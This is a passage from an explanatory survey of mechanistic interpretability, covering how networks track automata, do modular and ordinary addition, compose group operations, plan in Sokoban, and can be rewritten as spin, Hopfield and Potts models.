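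For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden machine, or whether a useful one exists. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like belief states. Of 13 candidates, five predicted the next token better as a mixture than any single feature in the group did. Only one of those five, which seems to concern grammatical person, also scored positively when Levinson tried to steer the model's text with it. Random groups of features scored nearly as well on steering, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

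### The right automaton, the wrong steps

Finding correct beliefs in a network's activations doesn't show how the network computed them. An ideal observer updates its belief after every symbol, starting from the previous belief. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that the attention layer of a one-layer transformer instead adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on symbols further back. The sums form a different fractal from the correct one, and the MLP layer then brings them close to the correct beliefs.

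Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer can compute any finite automaton's states in far fewer layers than the string has symbols. In an automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of b's, each a is an instruction to stay in the current state and each b is an instruction to switch to the other. Two neighbouring instructions combine into one, so "switch, switch" becomes "stay". Combining neighbouring pairs in rounds reduces eight instructions to one in three rounds, and a thousand to one in ten.

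Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the string. These come from breaking the automaton into counters and simple memory units. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which each part can depend on the parts before it. If a block of layers can track each part, the stacked blocks can track the whole automaton. For parity, one layer is enough, as in the counting program that Shaw and colleagues compared with their step-by-step one.

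Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. The networks had at most 16 layers, too few to process one symbol per layer. For every automaton, the best run was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. On parity, accuracy fell when the strings contained an unusual number of 1s or were longer than those in training, while an LSTM remained perfectly accurate. As in Shaw and colleagues' experiments, these failures are what one would expect from a network that counts the 1s and looks up the answer. Liu and colleagues inferred the method mainly from these failures, and could interpret only a few simple networks directly.

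The two-state automaton describes such a network almost perfectly on ordinary strings of 100 symbols. But it has no variable for the count, so it can't be used to predict that the network will fail when the count is unusual. An engineer who relied on the automaton would expect the network to work on strings of any length. Liu and colleagues got transformers to work step by step by having them write out intermediate states and favour recent symbols, and these networks handled longer strings.

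Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned language models to track objects through a series of rearrangements, then looked for the steps the models used. Combining eight rearrangements one at a time would take seven layers, while combining them repeatedly in pairs would take three. To distinguish these methods, the researchers read the objects' current order from each layer and swapped activations between inputs.

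Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model worked one step at a time. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements, as in Liu and colleagues' construction. Others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible orders, and then combined neighbours to find the right one. Models had trouble using this second method reliably, and on long sequences the choice of method sometimes made a large difference. Which method a model learned depended heavily on chance, although first training the model on a related task could influence this.

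## Matching a network to a known algorithm

Decompilation and automaton extraction start with the network and produce whatever description fits it. Researchers can also start by guessing that the network runs a known algorithm. They work out what the weights and activations would look like if the guess were right, and look for those patterns in the network. Then they try to disprove the guess, for instance by deleting the parts the algorithm needs and checking that the network fails. If they can't disprove it, much of what people know about the algorithm also applies to the network.

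Two algorithms can produce the same traces on the data examined, as counting and step-by-step tracking did for parity. A match is therefore convincing only if researchers have identified rival algorithms and tested something on which those algorithms differ.

### Adding on a circle

The most studied case is modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs for p = 113 and worked out how it correctly adds the pairs it wasn't trained on.

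The algorithm they found places the numbers around a circle. Let w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next. The embedding turns a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

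Finally, each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This is highest when c is the correct answer. The last step doesn't need to multiply inputs again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store. The network doesn't need to compute the remainder either, since a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

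Take p = 5 and the sum 3 + 4, whose answer is 2. With k = 1, each number is 72° from the next, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the coordinates of 144°, where 2 sits. The scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
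| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding the second makes its lead much larger. The larger lead matters a lot when p = 113, because on any single circle the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Other training runs produce different frequencies, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice to the random initial weights.

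As evidence, Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings contained only six sizeable frequencies out of a possible 56, and that the later layers used five of them. The values along the directions in the MLP layer that feed the output matched the cosines and sines of w(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of their variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network clearly worse, while deleting everything else reduced its loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, by 70%.

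Nanda and colleagues also used the match to explain "grokking", in which networks like this one get the training examples right early on but get new ones right only much later, and quite suddenly. They deleted the five frequencies at different points in training to measure how much the network relied on the circles. The network memorized the training examples for the first 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the circular algorithm over the next 8,000, while its results on new examples barely changed. Those results jumped only once training had removed the memorized answers.

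### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and found that very similar networks can use a different one. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention weights. Ordinary attention can multiply two inputs together because both the weights and the values they multiply can depend on the input. With constant weights, the layer can only add them.

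The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. For 3 + 4 with p = 5, the midpoint of 216° and 288° lies in the direction of 252°. Doubling that angle gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, and so the answer is again 2. ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for a candidate c is roughly

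|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The sums 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 have the same answer, but 0 and 2 are further apart on the circle:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, either sum | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Pizza, 3 + 4 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
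| Pizza, 0 + 2 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

If the two inputs are exactly opposite on a circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the possible answers. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used the factor to tell the algorithms apart, measuring how much of the variation in the correct answer's score remains when the distance between the inputs is held fixed. This share should be low for a pizza network and high for a clock network. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Cutting the embeddings down to three circles left the ordinary network with perfect accuracy but reduced the constant-attention network's accuracy to 91.4%.

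A looser test would not have distinguished the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. When the researchers kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, but the clock formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) similarly reports that formulas from one algorithm explained 81% of the variance in artificial data built from the other. Someone who had never thought of the pizza algorithm could easily have taken such a figure as support for the clock.

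Networks can also learn algorithms other than these two. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the study of those algorithms to future work.

### One algorithm or two?

Later researchers have disputed whether the clock and the pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at what goes into their MLP neurons. In both, each neuron received roughly a wave in a plus a wave in b:

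cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2·cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ shifts the wave and differs between neurons. The right-hand side contains the pizza's distance factor, and a pure clock would not have it. The team found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

This shows that the supposed clock network begins like a pizza network, but not that the two are alike throughout. The test that separated them used their outputs and found a large difference. Networks can share a first step and still differ in how well later steps remove the effect of distance. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored at least 0.976 on the distance test, even further on the clock side than the original clock network.

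*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) resolves the dispute by describing both networks more abstractly. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2 and remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 5. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but a neuron can do something similar by firing when the answer lies within a certain arc of its circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so the arcs for different frequencies have few numbers in common, and the correct answer is the one that gets the most support overall. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p, and the trained networks fitted this closely.

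This description covers clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs, but it is less specific about each. An engineer can't use it to predict whether a particular network is less confident when the inputs are opposite, which was the pizza account's most useful prediction.

### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. For this group, the network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

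*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalized the clock to any finite group. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every operation a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

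In a network trained on shuffles, the traces for two representations explained 85% of the variance in the outputs. The embeddings used only the 17 dimensions that these representations need, out of a possible 120.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment but found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, its neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of shuffles that have something in common, such as all the shuffles that move the card in slot 1 to slot 5.

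One neuron can detect this as follows. Give the five slots the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the number of the slot from which the second shuffle fills slot 5, and subtracts the number of the slot to which the first shuffle sends card 1. If these are the same slot, the card ends up in slot 5 and the result is zero:

| First shuffle sends card 1 to | Second shuffle fills slot 5 from | Difference | Neuron's output | Card 1 ends in slot 5? |
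|---|---|---|---|---|
| slot 2 | slot 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| slot 2 | slot 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 | no |
| slot 2 | slot 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 | no |

When the neuron fires, card 1 is certainly not in slot 5, so the output layer lowers the score of every candidate that would put it there. The last row shows the neuron's weakness, which is that it sometimes fails to fire when it should because ReLU turns negative differences into zero. Stander and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the weakness. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell sharply, which the matrix account does not predict.

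The two accounts seemed equally good because they predict nearly the same outputs. For one of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of cards that ab and c send to the same slot, minus one. A network that checks cards one at a time will therefore produce scores that resemble traces, even if it never multiplies the representation's matrices.

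*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed how the accounts fit together. There are 25 combinations of a card and a final slot, and a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each. All the neurons in such a circuit use the same five slot numbers, which come from five evenly spaced vectors that the representation's matrices rearrange among themselves. The network therefore does use the representation, but to number the slots rather than to multiply matrices.

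Sharing the slot numbers also solves the problem of the silent neurons. A candidate answer places five cards, and each placement has a matching neuron. Across those five neurons, every slot number is added once and subtracted once, so the five differences add up to zero. For the correct answer, each difference is zero and no neuron fires. If the five slot numbers are all different, any wrong answer makes some of the differences nonzero. Since they still add up to zero, at least one must be positive, and its neuron fires against that answer.

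This account is more complete than the two before it, but it explains only about half of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained. In many of the others, some neurons were missing or used different slot numbers. Wu and colleagues found this gap by trying to turn their explanation into a proof of each network's accuracy. All the networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so those patterns were not enough to establish the algorithm. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset algorithm as described and got similar results, so the original results were weak evidence for that algorithm.

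Theory may eventually let researchers predict which of these patterns will appear. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how training leads to representations for arbitrary finite groups.

### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, although the task itself isn't circular. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with six to eight billion parameters on sums of two numbers below 100. It found that the models represent a number as a generalized helix, which has two parts: a quantity that grows steadily with the number, and the number's positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 27 + 35, moving 7 steps and then 5 steps around the circle of period 10 would give 2, the last digit of the answer, and moving 27 steps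 and then 35 steps around the circle of period 100 would give 62.

To test whether the helix affects the answer, the researchers gave the model GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations at that number with the helix for the right one, which only nine coordinates are needed to describe. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points. Using the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.3, and using the nine coordinates that best summarize the activations statistically raised it by 6.1. The researchers also found a helix for a + b at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. They conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, in which attention heads bring the two helices together and MLP layers combine them.

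The evidence for the helix is much stronger than the evidence for the clock, because a model that represents numbers as helices would probably represent the answer as a helix too, whichever algorithm it used. The pizza algorithm, for example, also takes two points on a circle and ends with a point for their sum. But the helix is an incomplete description of numbers in these models. On three of the five other tasks tested, including integer division, it did worse than the statistical summary.

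*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. Each tends to respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to other patterns, and together they favour 158. The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to such heuristics. But they counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped with the heuristic's by more than 60%, so a matched neuron may also do something else.

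Most of the evidence behind these conflicting conclusions is compatible. In the modular addition networks, each neuron also fires when the answer falls in a certain range on its circle. Someone who examined those neurons one at a time could fairly describe them as a bag of heuristics, although together they carry out a single algorithm. The remaining disagreement is over whether the neurons in a language model are organized as systematically. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features exist but think they are only part of the mechanism. If they are right, errors should cluster on sums that few heuristics cover. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if the model used a clean clock algorithm.

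*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) brings the two views closer together. In the language model Llama, it finds a sparse set of addition neurons, grouped by the period of the circle they work with. On cyclic questions, such as those about months, Llama uses the same circles as for ordinary addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than the twelve-position clock one might expect. Changing the model's position on these circles changed its answers, even though the researchers had located the circles using only addition problems.

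### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) proposes that a transformer does this by running gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, inside its layers.

The idea is easiest to see when the task is to fit a line y = m·x to N examples. Gradient descent starts from m = 0 and moves m in the direction that reduces the average squared error. After one step of size η, the prediction for a new input x′ is

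(η/N) · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … ) · x′

An attention layer without softmax can compute exactly this if it uses x′ as the query, the earlier inputs as keys and their outputs as values. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. Multiplying each input by its output and adding the results gives 2 + 8 = 10, so the prediction is (0.4/2) × 10 × 3 = 6, which is correct because each output is twice its input.

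Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on many small regression problems and found that a single layer closely matched one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Fu and colleagues later found that the layers of a transformer trained on linear regression improve their predictions at about the rate of Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Even for this simple task, the best match depends on the architecture and on which algorithms the researchers compare it with.

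The claim is much weaker for ordinary language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi pointed out that these models learn from natural text, not from prompts consisting only of regression examples. They compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two behave differently, for example in how sensitive they are to the order of the examples. The formula above sums over the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result.

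Other researchers had reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning change a language model's internal states in similar ways. Deutch and colleagues applied the same similarity measures to untrained models, which can't learn in context, and found scores about as high. The measures evidently reflected something about the architecture. Gradient descent is a good description of some small transformers trained on regression, but the literal claim that pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent lacks support. A looser claim, that the prompt has an effect similar to some kind of training, is harder to test because it predicts less.

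### Search inside a puzzle player

In 2025, two teams identified a planning algorithm in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent and learned from rewards alone, with no planning procedure built in. But it solves more puzzles when given extra computing steps before it moves, which suggests that it uses those steps to plan.

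In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the network's plans from its activations. For each square of the board, the classifiers predict the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Changing these plans inside the network changed its actions. The plans grew in a way that resembled bidirectional search, a textbook method that works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two paths meet.

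In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues then traced part of the mechanism in the weights. Some groups of activations represent moves in a particular direction, and certain weights extend a path from one square to the next, forward from a box or backward from a target. Better paths have stronger activations, and paths with weaker activations fade.

The network also differs from textbook bidirectional search. A standard search program tracks the whole board, including every box's position, while this network plans for each box separately. Each of its layers has its own version of the plan. These differences matter because a complete bidirectional search will find a solution whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Nobody has shown that the network has this guarantee, and planning for one box at a time could fail when boxes block each other.

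## Rewriting networks as models from statistical physics

Matching a network to an algorithm works only if somebody guesses the algorithm. Statistical physics offers translations that don't require this guess. It studies systems of many simple parts that influence one another, such as the atoms in a magnet, and some networks match such a system exactly. But physicists often calculate averages over many similar systems, while a safety engineer wants to know about one particular network.

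### Spins, energy and phases

A spin is a variable with two values, +1 and −1. A coupling J between two spins adds −J·s₁·s₂ to the system's energy, so when J is positive, the energy is lower if the spins agree. A field acts on a single spin and lowers the energy for one of its two values.

The Boltzmann distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature, so low-energy states are more likely. Two spins with a coupling of 1 agree 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 60% of the time at a temperature of 5.

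Large systems can have phases, which are distinct kinds of overall behaviour. In a magnet, most spins point the same way at low temperature, while at high temperature they point in random directions. The change between these phases happens suddenly at a particular temperature.

### A memory made of spins

The oldest exact match is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982 as a model of memory. It has N neurons with values of +1 or −1, and every neuron is connected to every other. To store a set of patterns ξ, the network gets the weights

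w(i,j) = (1/N) · (sum over patterns of ξ(i)·ξ(j))

so two neurons have a positive weight if they agree in most of the patterns. The energy is

E = −½ · (sum over i ≠ j of w(i,j)·s(i)·s(j))

where the ½ is there because the sum counts each pair twice. The network updates one neuron at a time, setting it to the sign of its weighted input. An update never raises the energy, so the network eventually settles.

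Suppose four neurons store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, −1, +1). Each weight is ¼ or −¼, and the energy starts at 0. The last neuron receives a total input of −¾ from the other three, so it flips to −1. This restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −1.5.

The weights of a Hopfield network are the couplings of a spin system, so the translation is exact. It let physicists calculate how many patterns the network can store. With random patterns and many neurons, recall breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or about 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. The energy formula holds for every Hopfield network, but this limit is an average over random patterns. A network that stores many similar patterns can fail with far fewer.

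### Summing out a hidden unit

A Boltzmann machine is a network whose neurons take random values that follow the Boltzmann distribution. In the restricted version, visible units hold the data, and hidden units connect only to visible ones. Adding up the probabilities for a hidden unit's two values removes that unit without changing the distribution of the data.

Take two visible spins and one hidden spin h, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a temperature of 1. The energy is −h·(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂). Adding the terms for h = +1 and h = −1 gives

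e^(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) + e^(−w₁s₁ − w₂s₂) = 2·cosh(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

This is 2·cosh(w₁ + w₂) when the visible spins agree and 2·cosh(w₁ − w₂) when they disagree. Two spins joined directly by a coupling J would have terms proportional to e^J and e^(−J). The ratios match if

J = ½ · ln[cosh(w₁ + w₂) / cosh(w₁ − w₂)]

With both weights equal to 1, J is about 0.66:

| Visible spins | Sum over the hidden unit | Probability |
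|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 7.52 | 39.5% |
| +1, −1 | 2.00 | 10.5% |
| −1, +1 | 2.00 | 10.5% |
| −1, −1 | 7.52 | 39.5% |

The two-spin system gives exactly the right probabilities for the data, but it has no hidden unit. Weights of 2 and 0.70 would give the same coupling, so we cannot recover the original weights from it. The translation is therefore behaviourally but not mechanistically faithful.

A hidden unit with more than two connections can also produce couplings among three or more spins. For example, with a bias of 1 and weights of 1 to three visible spins, it produces a coupling of 0.41 between each pair, a field of 0.41 on each spin, and a three-way coupling of −0.25. The three-way coupling disfavours states in which the product of the three spins is +1. If the bias were zero, the three-way coupling would vanish, and any coupling beyond the pairs would need at least four visible spins.

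Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, derived a formula for the couplings of every order between visible units. The highest possible order is the largest number of visible units that share a hidden unit. They also proved that a real-valued Gaussian hidden unit produces only pair couplings, while any other type produces couplings of all orders for general weights. Summing out a Gaussian unit connected to two visible units by weights w₁ and w₂ gives the coupling J = w₁w₂, so a machine with many such units has the energy of a Hopfield network, with each hidden unit storing one pattern.

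Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025) explain in *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that, under this equivalence, the point at which a Hopfield network has too many patterns to recall them corresponds to the point at which a Boltzmann machine has so many hidden units that it overfits its data. Strictly, this holds only for machines with two-valued weights, like Hopfield's patterns, though later work extends it.

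A full list of couplings is far too long to write out for realistic data. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, 80 million triples, and about 10²³⁶ possible couplings of all orders. But when Bulso and Roudi examined machines trained on handwritten digits of this size, the couplings were mostly of low order. In such cases a short list can be a good approximation, although not an exact translation.

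The couplings also depend on how the translator writes the data, so two exact translations can give a reader very different impressions. Writing "off" as 0 instead of −1 gives the machine with two visible units a coupling of 2.65 and a field of −1.33 on each unit, but leaves its probabilities unchanged. In *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines* (2024), Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues trained machines on samples from spin systems with known couplings. Formulas based on 0 and 1 often gave strong couplings that didn't exist, while their formulas for +1 and −1 recovered the true ones.

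### Reading couplings in proteins

Biologists use such couplings to infer which parts of a folded protein are in contact. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, so two that are far apart in the chain may end up touching. Amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution, so a strong coupling between two positions suggests contact. Each position needs 21 possible values, one for each of the 20 amino acids and one for a gap. Physicists call spins with more than two values Potts spins.

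In *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2018) trained restricted Boltzmann machines on 20 families of related proteins. For one family they used 8,062 sequences and 100 hidden units. One hidden unit responded to positions 11 and 35, which a chemical bridge joins in most of the sequences. Another responded to opposite electric charges at positions 45 and 49. Penalizing weights spread over many positions during training made the units much easier to read and only slightly worsened the fit.

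To calculate the coupling between two positions, Tubiana and colleagues changed both amino acids and compared the effect on the sequence's log probability with the sum of the effects of changing each alone. If the positions were independent, the combined effect would equal that sum. Across 17 families, the couplings predicted contacts about as well as a leading method that fits pair couplings directly, although training the machines took much more computation.

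Decelle, Navas Gómez and Seoane (2025), in *Inferring Higher-Order Couplings with Neural Networks*, extended the formulas to three-way couplings between Potts spins, using an approximation to avoid summing over every possible sequence. They trained a machine on 49,527 sequences from another family and tracked its couplings during training. It began to predict contacts better than the pairwise methods only when three-way couplings appeared, even though the predictions still used only the pair couplings. A likely explanation is that a model without three-way couplings has to account for the effects of groups through its pair couplings, which distorts them.

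These couplings describe the proteins more than they describe the steps the network takes to model them. Researchers could check the couplings against contacts measured in experiments. Someone who extracted couplings from a language model would rarely have such an independent check.

### Attention as a memory

Transformers don't look much like magnets, but a newer kind of Hopfield network leads directly to attention. In the original network, the energy depends on the square of the overlap between the current state and each pattern. Modern Hopfield networks use a function that grows faster than the square, so the closest pattern dominates and more patterns fit. In one version the function is exponential and the states are vectors of ordinary numbers. Its update is

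new state = sum over patterns of pᵢ·xᵢ, where p = softmax(β·xᵢ·state)

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer et al., 2020) points out that the update rule of a modern Hopfield network with continuous states is the attention formula, with the current state as the query and the stored patterns as the keys. The constant β in the rule acts as an inverse temperature. In a transformer, it is usually 1 divided by the square root of the key's dimension.

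Suppose the memory holds the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and starts from (0.8, 0.2). With β = 10, one update gives (0.998, 0.002), almost exactly the first pattern. With β = 1, it gives (0.65, 0.35), and further updates move towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns. An attention head can likewise pick out one token or blend several.

The match is exact for the attention weights of any one head, including a trained one, but not necessarily for its output. In the derivation in *Flipped Classroom* (2024), the values are computed from the keys. An ordinary head has a separate value matrix, so it can search by one property and return another, as an induction head does. A transformer also applies each head only once before moving to a layer with different weights, so it doesn't settle into the low points of a single energy function. The stored patterns come from the prompt, so the memory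 is different for every input.

The new prediction is that, if the patterns are far enough apart, the number such a memory can hold grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors, and one update is enough to retrieve a pattern almost perfectly (*Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation*, 2022). This suggests that a single head could find one token in a very long text, but whether a given trained head does so depends on its keys.

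### Attention as a Potts model

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, found a different match by changing the attention layer. They treat a sentence as a row of Potts spins, with one possible value per word. The energy depends on J(i,j), which determines how strongly positions i and j interact, and on U, which determines how well two words go together. If one word is missing, each candidate word a gets the score

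sum over j of β·J(i,j)·U(a, word at j)

and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In factored attention, the attention weights A depend only on positions and the values V only on words, so the score of a candidate is

sum over j of A(i,j)·V(a, word at j)

The two formulas are the same if A = β·J and V = U. Since attention weights are never negative, the match as written also requires the couplings between positions to have the same sign.

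Rende and colleagues removed attention heads' ability to attend to a word because of what it is. In "The capital of France is", the resulting factored head could give more weight to the fourth word, but it would do so in every sentence. This design suits proteins, where a position keeps its role across a protein family, much better than ordinary text.

A test of the match used 3,000 artificial sequences from a known Potts model with 20 positions and 20 possible values at each position. One layer of factored attention reached the best possible loss and recovered the couplings. One layer of ordinary attention did worse. Three ordinary layers did better than one, but their attention weights did not directly give the couplings.

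The physics also predicts that more training data should at first make the factored layer worse on new sequences. The error should peak when there are as many training sequences as positions, then fall. The calculation assumes very long sequences, replaces the discrete spins with continuous variables and uses a simpler loss. In simulations of the discrete model without these assumptions, the error also rose and then fell, but it peaked at a different amount of training data.

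### Tokens as particles

*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) models a whole stack of attention layers by treating each token as a moving particle and each layer as a moment in time. Attention moves every token according to a weighted average of the others. The paper proves that if the weights are the same in every layer, the tokens tend to gather around limiting shapes. The kind of shape depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix, which describe how it stretches or shrinks space in different directions.

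In simplified models where the tokens stay on a sphere, they can all merge into a single point. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) proves that this eventually happens at any temperature when the sphere has at least three dimensions. These results are rigorous for the simplified models, but the models leave out the MLP layers and allow unlimited depth.

Later papers show how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) lets tokens attend only to earlier ones, as language models do. With the simplest value matrix, the tokens still end up at one point, but they can first stay in several clusters for a very long time. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) uses random weight matrices and finds that two tokens may either merge or end up on opposite sides of the sphere.

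A real language model would be useless if its tokens merged completely, because it could no longer tell them apart. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how tokens spread out in eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers. For each of 96 documents, they calculated two numbers at almost every layer. The first is the document's distance from the other documents relative to the spread of its own tokens, which would become very large if the tokens merged into one point. The second is the effective number of directions in which those tokens vary.

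In the deeper layers of all eight models, these numbers stayed close to 1.08 and 117. Song and colleagues then replaced the weights inside the layers with random ones in 156 runs. With small random weights, most runs drifted towards collapse, where the tokens are close together and vary in few directions. With large weights, most drifted towards noise, where documents become hard to distinguish. Some runs passed through the trained models' region but didn't stay there.

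The researchers also fitted an equation for the movement from one layer to the next, as if a force acted on the two numbers. In trained models the force pulls the numbers back towards the central region from every direction, while in untrained models it pulls them back along one direction and pushes them away along another. The fit assumes that, within each group of models, the force depends only on the two numbers, not on the layer or model. The clustering theorems apply to simpler networks of unlimited depth, so they don't rule out such behaviour, but they seem to describe small random weights better than trained ones.

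Song and colleagues also interpret the training of the language model Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a warning from Bahri and colleagues that networks learn far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a qualitative change in training.

### Very wide networks and random weights

Some theories describe networks before training, when the weights are random. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many independent contributions, so its input follows a bell curve, and physicists can calculate how signals travel through the network without knowing the individual weights.

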